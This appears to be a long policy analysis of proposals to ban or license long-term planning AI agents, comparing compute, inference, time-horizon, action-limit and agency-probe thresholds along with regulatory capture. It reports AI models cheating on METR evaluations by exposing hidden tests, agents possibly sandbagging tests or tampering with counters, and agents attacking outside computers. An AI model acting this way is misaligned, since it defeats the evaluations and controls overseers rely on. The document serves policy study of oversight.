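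Sanders had tried a blunter method in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, with a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill would control a resource, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, but would not distinguish between its uses. A data centre for medical image analysis would have to wait along with one for training planning agents.

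### What would stay legal

A ban on dangerous planners would still allow powerful AI that does not plan. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote the *Science* article, has proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions in the form of probabilities. Bengio hopes it could speed up research and serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm.

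A manufacturer could ask such a system how likely a new supplier is to deliver on time, or what a year of pumps would cost under each contract. A human buyer would then decide.

A good predictor provides most of what a planner needs. Someone could write a program that uses Scientist AI to forecast the savings from thousands of possible purchasing plans, carries out the best one and repeats the process every morning. Together, the program and Scientist AI would be a long-term planning agent, though neither is one by itself. Cohen's version of the ban covers this case because it would also forbid running algorithms that produce arbitrarily competent plans given enough computing power. It would be hard to enforce, because the added program might be short and would require no large training run that anyone could report.

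### The purchasing agent under a ban

Suppose the law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The purchasing agent is a long-term planner because its developer rewards it for savings over a whole year. The agent is legal if the developer trains a small model for the job with 10²¹ FLOP, but if the developer starts from a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trains it on the same reward, the project is illegal from the first day. Offering to cap the value of contracts or to submit the agent to tests would not make the project legal.

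The developer could still sell other products, such as a large model trained purely to imitate experienced buyers or an adviser along the lines of Scientist AI. The imitator would switch to the cheaper pump supplier if those buyers usually do, and the adviser could work out when the switch would pay for itself. The manufacturer would lose only the savings that a superhuman planner could find but these systems would miss. That loss may be small in purchasing, but it could be far larger in a field such as drug development, where people often don't know which long plan will work.

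The other proposals would treat the agent differently. Mitchell and colleagues would allow even the large version if it worked through a fixed set of tools, though they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain the account. The MIRI treaty would ban new training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for any purpose. The Statement on Superintelligence would not apply to an agent that was better than people only at buying parts.

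### The cost of banning harmless systems

On the podcast, Kraus asked how the ban could avoid covering systems that help people. Cohen replied that it would certainly cover some harmless ones. He said research into which agents would take an opportunity to escape could reduce the number, but he was not optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary and thought it too dangerous to wait for one.

How good this reply is depends on the size of the harm and the chance of it. Let q be the chance that an agent above the line is dangerous, H the harm it would then do, and B the benefit of a harmless one. Banning the agent is better than allowing it when

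q × H > (1 − q) × B

With the 20% risk from the earlier example, a ban is worthwhile if the harm would be more than four times the benefit. If a regulator had a test that unsafe agents could not recognise, a pass would lower the risk to 2.6%, and the harm would have to be more than about 38 times the benefit to justify a ban. The lack of a reliable test therefore makes a ban much easier to justify. Cohen fears human extinction, a harm that would far exceed both thresholds, so it makes sense for him to accept many false alarms.

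The weakness of this calculation is that a large enough H justifies banning almost anything, however small q is. Scher and colleagues rely on a 10% chance of extinction, a figure taken from surveys and expert opinion about AI in general. Nobody has measured the chance that a particular class of planner would cause extinction, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of it. Someone who thinks the risk from the purchasing agent is one in a billion can accept all of Cohen's reasoning about tests and still reject the ban.

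The harm a ban does also depends on how long it lasts, and its limits on research may prolong it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a record of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers would have to build that record on models the treaty allows, so Cohen's objection to evidence from weaker agents would apply. Unless better theory can answer that objection, the harmless systems would stay illegal along with the dangerous ones.

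## Deciding which systems a ban covers

How many harmless systems a ban covers depends on how the law identifies the dangerous ones. Inspectors need a property they can check, ideally before the system exists, because the ban applies to building it. Lawmakers could choose the designer's purpose, the amount of computation used in training, the amount the finished system uses on a task, the length of task it can complete, or the number of actions it may take unsupervised.

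### The designer's purpose

The definition of a long-term planning agent depends on what its algorithm is designed to do. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen described the target as agents "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". Training code provides evidence of this purpose because it specifies what earns reward and the period over which the reward is totalled. For example, a purchasing agent's code might reward it for twelve months of savings. Code that reset the total every week would suggest a much shorter planning period. Only someone with access to the code can check this, so outsiders would have to trust the inspector.

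A ban based on purpose alone would be far too broad, since it would cover even a small program that plans the felling of a forest over forty years. The ban therefore also has a capability threshold.

The test also misses planners that nobody set out to build. As with Scientist AI, a customer could turn a model that only answers questions into a planner by adding a short search program, and both the customer and the model's developer could truthfully describe a modest purpose. A model rewarded for finishing increasingly long coding jobs might also learn to plan far ahead without any document mentioning it. And once purpose determines whether a project is legal, developers will write their documents to satisfy inspectors.

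### Training compute and how a threshold ages

Training compute is much easier to check. Osogami gives a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator can do this sum before training starts and later compare it with the number of chips the data centre used and for how long.

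This probably explains why lawmakers like to use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump repealed, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold meant extra duties for the developer, but a badly placed threshold does far more harm when crossing it is a crime. Osogami accepts that both figures are arbitrary, although he knows of no better way to assess existential risk from a model.

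A threshold also goes out of date. If efficiency improves by a factor f each year, a capability that now needs C FLOP of training will need

C / fᵗ

after t years. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁶ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years.

The factor may be higher by now. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. The estimate covers progress on easily measured tasks, so it does not convert directly into training efficiency. But if efficiency gains had sped up in the same proportion, efficiency would now triple in six months and rise ninefold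 in a year.

| Assumed yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4.2-fold (1.3 times the pace) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 9-fold (twice the pace) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 27-fold (three times the pace) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²¹ |

The last three rows are extrapolations. They also assume that the faster pace lasts for three years, which nobody knows.

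The model behind the purchasing agent took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which put it over a limit of 10²⁶. Even at the slowest rate, the developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP one year later and stay within the law. To prevent that, the regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The first cut would already put the limit below the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so a developer who used 2024 methods to build another harmless model of that size would be committing a crime.

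### Computation during use

Another weakness of training thresholds is that a developer can make a system more capable without training it further. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the large gains of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs. Over several months, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25%. They credited much of the progress to reinforcement learning that improved models' reasoning. Models trained this way also tend to use more computation on each answer.

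Search shows most clearly how this works. Say a language model proposes purchasing plans, and one in a hundred of them is better than anything a human buyer would find. A separate program forecasts the savings from each plan and keeps the best. The chance that n proposals include at least one excellent plan is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 1% for a single proposal, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. The model's training compute is the same in all three cases. The result is only as good as the forecasts, though, because a search also favours plans whose savings the program has overestimated.

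An obvious remedy is to limit inference compute, the computation a trained system spends on a task. The operator of the computers can measure it, but that might be a cloud company, the customer or anyone who has downloaded a model. Osogami raises several further problems:

- Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute. The growth depends on the model, the task and the search method.
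- Several users can run the same randomised search without knowing about each other. Each stays under the limit, while the chance rises that one of them finds an excellent solution, or a loophole that violates an important constraint.
- It is often unclear what counts as one run, because a system can store results and use them later.
- An agent can train itself on the results of a long search until it produces the same sequence of steps almost instantly.

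Whether the purchasing agent is legal can depend on how its runs are counted. If it uses 10¹⁸ FLOP on planning each morning, it uses 2.5 × 10²⁰ over 250 working days. Under a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per task, the agent is legal if each morning is a separate task and illegal if the whole year is one task. If it reads Monday's forecasts on Tuesday, the two mornings could be counted either as separate tasks or as parts of the same one.

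A limit on inference compute would also cover long, harmless calculations, such as a search for a mathematical proof, and miss models that developers have designed to run on unusually little compute. These are strong objections to a ban on all use above a fixed limit, but weaker objections to a duty to report exceptionally heavy use, because a mistake there results only in some paperwork.

### Measured time horizons

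Regulators could instead measure what a system can do. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A law would have to state a success rate as well as a length. With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only three.

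The measurement can also depend on a judgement about cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, its draft submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

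| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law banned systems with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by METR's standard method and illegal by the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That approach is reasonable for a research organisation but would be a poor basis for a criminal charge.

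If the law used the standard method, less trustworthy models might also have a better chance of staying legal, because a model's measured horizon falls each time it cheats on a task it could have completed honestly. METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat, so an evaluator could change the legal result by rewriting the instructions. An agent that recognised the test could also fail on purpose.

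The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A 55% rise would move an unchanged system from two hours to 3.1, past a legal limit of three hours. Very capable models are even harder to measure. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate an upper bound.

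Whoever measured systems for a ban would need more time and authority than METR has had. METR measures some models late and skips others for lack of capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September evaluation, and it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of that model as formal oversight.

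Even a precise measurement might be a poor guide to what the purchasing agent can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences, which METR acknowledges, between METR's tasks and real work. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or involve serious consequences for mistakes. A buyer negotiates with suppliers on a fixed budget and can stop a production line with one bad order. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks.

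One figure per model also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of the work in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. A limit on the time horizon could therefore ban a coding tool that finishes well-defined, week-long jobs and allow a superb negotiator that cannot program.

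### Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions

Osogami would regulate what an agent does, regardless of how its developer built it. He starts from the action space, the set of actions an agent can take. People design this set, so they can leave out anything dangerous in itself, like launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions, such as writing a document, searching the web or calling another program, should each be harmless in normal circumstances. But thousands of harmless actions, chosen to serve a goal, might together produce a catastrophe.

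He calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its existential risk is low and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. The basic rule is:

if all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, an agent may take T actions in a row.

After T actions, the agent must either stop or continue under a person's careful supervision. If experience shows that sequences of T actions are strongly acceptable as well, the limit rises to T + 1. The evidence must hold from any normal starting point. Other methods in AI safety judge an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it, but nobody can observe that whole state, and nobody knows which part of it would give warning of a catastrophe.

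An appendix to the paper gives the reasoning in general form. Let g be an unknown function such that z, which can be a sequence of actions or a whole agent, is acceptable when g(z) ≤ 0. Assume that g changes by no more than the distance between two cases. Then if g(z₀) ≤ −ε, every z within a distance ε of z₀ satisfies

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + ε ≤ 0

and is acceptable. For sequences, the distance is the difference in length and ε is one step, so very low risk at 1,000 actions makes 1,001 acceptable. Compute thresholds can rest on the same argument. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP carry very low risk and one power of ten counts as a small step, 10²⁵ is acceptable. Both conclusions fail if risk jumps suddenly, as Cohen expects it to when an agent first sees through its tests. Whether safe short runs justify longer ones is also the main difficulty for staged deployment.

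The regulator has to decide which actions to count. Osogami suggests counting those with tangible effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software and dealings with people, but not individual tokens or internal reasoning. The purchasing agent could then compare a million plans without using any of its allowance, but every email and order would count.

For several agents, he replaces the sequence with a graph that records which actions led to which. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If the purchasing agent handed work to three helpers and each took 30 actions, the total would be at least 90, so a developer could not avoid the limit by dividing the job. A central controller can keep count, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other.

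Developers or deployers would submit

- a description of the actions the agent may take by itself;
- the longest sequence it may run before a person intervenes, with an explanation of how they count it;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and records of past use.

An authority would review the submission and decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would differ by type of agent, and an agent could count its own actions and shut down when it reached its limit. Developers or deployers who broke the rules would face penalties.

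Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research. He leaves open which actions to count and how to ensure that agents stop at the limit, and he has no solution for agents that happen to work together without communicating. He also acknowledges that malicious users could find loopholes and that the number of actions is only loosely related to risk. The argument assumes that strongly acceptable sequences leave the world in a state from which no single action could cause a catastrophe, and researchers would have to verify this assumption.

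The gap over halting matters most for the agents Cohen worries about. An agent that could escape human control could probably also tamper with a counter inside its own software, so the counter would need to run on a system the agent cannot reach. The limit also has simpler workarounds. A developer could define "place this month's orders" as one action, or a manager could approve the next thousand actions without reading about the last thousand. The agent could also keep its twelve-month plan and resume it after each review.

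An action limit would also interrupt an agent that sends thousands of harmless delivery reminders, but miss one that needs only a few emails to hire someone to carry out the rest of its plan. More fundamentally, Osogami's rule governs use, so the developer may already have built the dangerous agent by the time the limit applies. He wants regulators to use the rule alongside training thresholds.

### Measuring agency directly

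In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) would look for goal-directed tendencies inside the finished model. They divide agency into three traits, which they treat as separate from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

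Their method uses probes, simple classifiers that learn to recognise a trait from a model's internal activity. One probe would measure the trait, and another would provide a direction in which to push the activity:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activity at some layer of the model, v is the direction associated with the trait, and α sets the size of the push. A controller would adjust α until the measured trait reached a chosen level between −1 and 1. For example, an inspector could require a purchasing agent to run with low independence so that it consulted a manager more often. Boddy and Joseph suggest mandatory tests, limits for particular industries, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and a ceiling above which further development or deployment would be illegal.

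Looking inside the model should make it harder for an agent to pass by behaving well during a test. But the proposal is untested, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs empirical validation. Researchers have used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's beliefs about a user's age or education, which is much simpler than measuring how persistently an agent pursues a goal. A ceiling on agency would also need a capability threshold, because a weak program can be persistent without being dangerous. The ceiling could not stop a developer from building the agent, because a model can be probed only after it exists.

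### Four systems compared

The five tests disagree about ordinary cases. Take four hypothetical systems:

- a chess engine trained with 10²² FLOP;
- a chatbot without tools, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rewarded for single replies;
- a coding agent that combines a general model, trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with outside software that searches for solutions and runs thousands of commands overnight;
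- the large version of the purchasing agent.

The limits and the figures for computation in the table are also invented.

| Test | Chess engine | Chatbot | Coding agent | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose: planning over months | Legal, although a postal game can last a year | Legal | Unclear: the model and the search software have different designers | Illegal |
| Training compute: above 10²⁶ FLOP | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal now, legal for an equally capable model in a year |
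| Inference compute: above 10²⁰ FLOP per task | Legal at 10¹⁷ per game | Legal at 10¹⁵ per reply | Illegal at 3 × 10²⁰ per job | Unclear: 10¹⁸ each morning, 2.5 × 10²⁰ a year |
| Time horizon: above 40 hours | Legal: it cannot attempt the tasks | Unclear: depends on the tools an evaluator adds | Unclear: depends on how the evaluator scores cheating | Unclear: the tasks do not cover purchasing |
| Unsupervised actions: above 1,000 | Legal | Legal: a person reads each reply | Illegal overnight, legal with frequent reviews | Illegal for a whole year, legal with frequent reviews |

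Cohen and colleagues would ban a system only if it has both a long-term purpose and enough training resources. In this table, only the purchasing agent meets both tests. The chatbot stays legal because it lacks a long-term purpose, and the chess engine because its training run was small. Combining the tests is much more precise than using either alone, and an inspector can apply them before the developer builds anything. But the coding agent also stays legal, even though it is built from a language model, as were the agents that broke into outside computers in 2026. If meeting either test were enough for a ban, the law would cover the coding agent, but also the harmless chatbot.

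A narrower correction would treat a model and the software around it as one system and judge the purpose of whoever combined them. The law would also need to lower its training-compute threshold or take inference compute into account, because the coding agent's model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator would then have to watch everyone who uses a capable model as well as the few companies that train one.

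## Licensing developers, and the risk of regulatory capture

When a law can't precisely separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, the legislature can require licenses for a broad class of systems and have officials approve them one at a time. Cohen's ban would outlaw harmless long-term planners along with dangerous ones, but licensing could permit the harmless ones. This helps only if officials can tell which planners are harmless and the companies they regulate don't steer their decisions.

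### From application to withdrawal

The United States does not license AI developers, but bills and research papers describe most of the parts that a licensing system would need.

Licensing needs a threshold for who must apply. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, bases its threshold on training compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This would make it hard for companies to get the limit raised quietly, and equally hard for officials to lower it as training became more efficient.

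The developer then submits evidence. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would have to hand over code, training data, model weights (the learned numbers inside the model) and architecture details whenever the government asked. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer also turn such material into a safety case, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument that identifies hazards, describes precautions and makes claims that evidence could prove false. For instance, the purchasing agent's developer might claim that the agent cannot reach the server that holds its off switch, and an examiner could hire hackers to try to disprove this.

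The authority also needs a standard of proof. In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that an agent is dangerous, H the harm it would then do and B the benefit of a harmless one. Granting a licence is worthwhile when

q < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the developer has to bring q below about 0.1%. If unsafe agents don't recognise the tests, passing two independent ones cuts the risk in the earlier example from 20% to about 0.3%, and passing a third cuts it to about 0.03%, which is low enough for a licence. But if unsafe agents recognise the tests, passing them doesn't lower the risk at all. The authority would then have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or relax its standard and approve agents on evidence that can't distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

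The authority can attach conditions when it approves an application. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict what advanced systems may do unsupervised in important social roles, control access to them, and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers.

Inspections show whether the developer keeps to those conditions. Bengio and colleagues propose giving outside auditors access to a model's internals from the start of development. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would have required audits every six months, with full access to the company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

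Finally, the authority must be able to withdraw its permission. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of that draft, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the risk must be imminent, the Secretary would have no grounds to act against an agent that behaved well while it waited for an opportunity.

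### Licensing a firm, a training run or a release

A licence can apply to a company, a single training run or the release of a finished model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would apply to companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would require reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify the company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board.

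| Licence for | Example | What the authority can examine | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company | Jayapal's charter | Management, security and past conduct | A dangerous project at a well-run company |
| A training run | Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under the MIRI treaty | The design, the planned computation and results from smaller models | How the finished agent will behave |
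| A release | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The finished agent | Harm during training or internal use |

Jayapal would partly cover the gap in a company licence by also requiring federal approval before a company releases a high-risk system.

A release licence comes too late for an agent that might escape before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, and a licence needed only to sell a model would not have applied to them. A training licence comes early enough, but the authority would have to decide before there is an agent to test, relying on design and theory, the same kinds of evidence Cohen would use to decide when to relax a ban.

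### What makes approval work for drugs and reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, identifies several features of this system that reduce risk. The developer tests the drug under a protocol agreed with the FDA and has to prove that it is safe and works at a series of approval gates. Riskier or more novel products face more tests. The FDA also has legal powers to see trial results and patient data.

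The agreed protocol matters because the company must commit to a measure of success before it knows the results. If a heart drug is supposed to reduce deaths over two years, the company can't decide afterwards to count improvements in mood. The FDA's own statisticians can then reanalyse the data.

Nuclear regulators in the United States have traditionally licensed reactors in two steps, with a permit to build and a later licence to operate. The applicant analyses a defined set of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, and calculates how the plant would respond. Because the regulator's engineers can check the calculation before construction begins, the building permit is the nearest precedent for licensing a training run.

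Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for the same approach to AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as happens with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He conceded that "safe" is still too vague to be a legal requirement, and proposed starting with proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He regarded this as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

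Red lines would give an examiner something definite to look for. But Russell also described large language models as black boxes whose workings people largely can't understand, so it is hard to see how a developer could supply the proof. Tests are a poor substitute because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, and a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested. Drugs and pipes don't behave differently because someone is testing them. Planning agents therefore lack the agreed test that approval depends on.

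Regulators may also be unable to judge the evidence. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build enough expertise to evaluate AI systems reliably, which is one of their reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. But someone in government still has to read the safety case and find any flaws.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a way to begin regulating without detailed tests. A regulator would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems secure, and closely supervise how they do so. It would write more specific rules as it learned. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. That seems reasonable for practices such as computer security or accident reporting. Assessing a company's practices is much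 less helpful for deciding whether an agent would escape if it could, because the company may not know either.

### Arguments for and against approval

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, would treat the lack of a test as a reason for licensing. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people did not know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, developers will produce good evidence about their agents only once they can't sell them without it. The institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* adds that AI companies currently have incentives not to be transparent.

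This argument is the best reply to anyone who wants to wait for reliable tests before introducing licences. It is also one of Russell's reasons for red lines, which he expects to push developers to research predictable and controllable systems. The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to trials, because a bad drug could harm only the people who took it, while an agent that escapes its trial could also harm people outside it. Developers could safely do the research on weaker agents, but Cohen objects that the results may not hold for stronger ones. Licensing would be most useful if it rewarded better theory or better methods of examining a model's internals.

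Requiring approval also gives companies a stronger incentive to comply than fines do. AI Now notes that rich technology companies can plan for fines in their annual budgets. The House draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that maximum, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million but 0.7% for one that brings in $50 billion. The larger company would lose far more if the regulator refused to let it release its next model.

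The main argument against requiring approval is that it causes delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists uses that licensing would hold up, including reading medical scans, matching patients to clinical trials and finding weaknesses in software. It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a medicine because it would slow progress across the whole economy.

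The risk of regulatory capture is a strong objection to licensing every powerful model, but a weaker one to licensing long-term planners. A system can read a scan or find a software bug without planning a year ahead, and Bengio and colleagues would protect low-risk uses and academic research from undue bureaucracy. They also argue that safety cases suit people who disagree about how capable AI will become, because it is easier to show that a limited system is safe. The burden would then be heaviest for the systems people have most reason to fear.

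The same commentary against an "FDA for AI" raises a problem that a narrower licence would not solve. Large companies can hire lawyers and survive a long wait for approval, but startups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't. A rule meant to restrain the largest companies might therefore protect them from competition.

### How close American law comes

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law requires developers to register and Illinois's requires them to undergo audits, but neither requirement makes a developer wait for permission. Registration identifies the companies that a state should watch, and an audit checks whether a company keeps its promises.

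The FRONTIER Act would replace these state laws with federal ones, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Representative Jay Obernolte. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The government would license the reviewers, not the developers. A new under secretary of commerce could authorise independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer could start a training run without applying for permission, although the Secretary of Commerce could stop it in an emergency.

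The bill may become stricter in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

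Other federal proposals come closer to a licence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow developers to release a model only if they comply with a government testing programme, but it would not require a finding that the model is safe. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and require federal approval for large systems that fall short of it. Jayapal's framework comes closest to full licensing, but she had not introduced it as a bill by late November. It also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a manufacturer that adapts someone else's model to run its purchasing would need a charter.

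The White House has chosen self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and prevent it from hacking other systems;
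- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles the inspection stage of a licence, but the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and planned for the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027. The accord gives no official the power to stop a company from releasing a model that an auditor finds dangerous.

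### How companies capture a regulator

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good law.

In the economist George Stigler's classic theory of regulatory capture (1971), established companies support strict rules such as licences because the rules keep out new competitors. Later theories also cover companies that weaken rules or persuade officials not to enforce them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The AI industry has all three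 features.

Expertise is probably the most important channel for regulatory capture with planning agents. Officials who don't understand a system have to ask the people who built it, and those people can choose what to disclose and move the discussion to details that only they know well. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this was like arguing with the military about its own statistics. Examiners of planning agents would depend heavily on the developer's interpretation of its own results, because they have no equivalent of the agreed trials that drug regulators use to check a company's claims.

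Regulatory capture can also occur when staff move between regulators and developers. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and a former official can lobby old colleagues. One interviewee expected the industry to be eager to hire the people who write the first AI rules. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. Other interviewees did not consider such moves a major problem in 2024.

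Lobbying gives companies more contact with policymakers than anyone else has. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Compliance costs can favor large companies, as regulatory capture does, even if nobody lobbies for that. If an application costs $20 million, it takes 40% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the House draft did by applying its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. But such an exemption would let a small company with rented computers build a dangerous agent without the same oversight.

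### What the evidence shows

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. They then coded the transcripts and compared them with press reports and research.

| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
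| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

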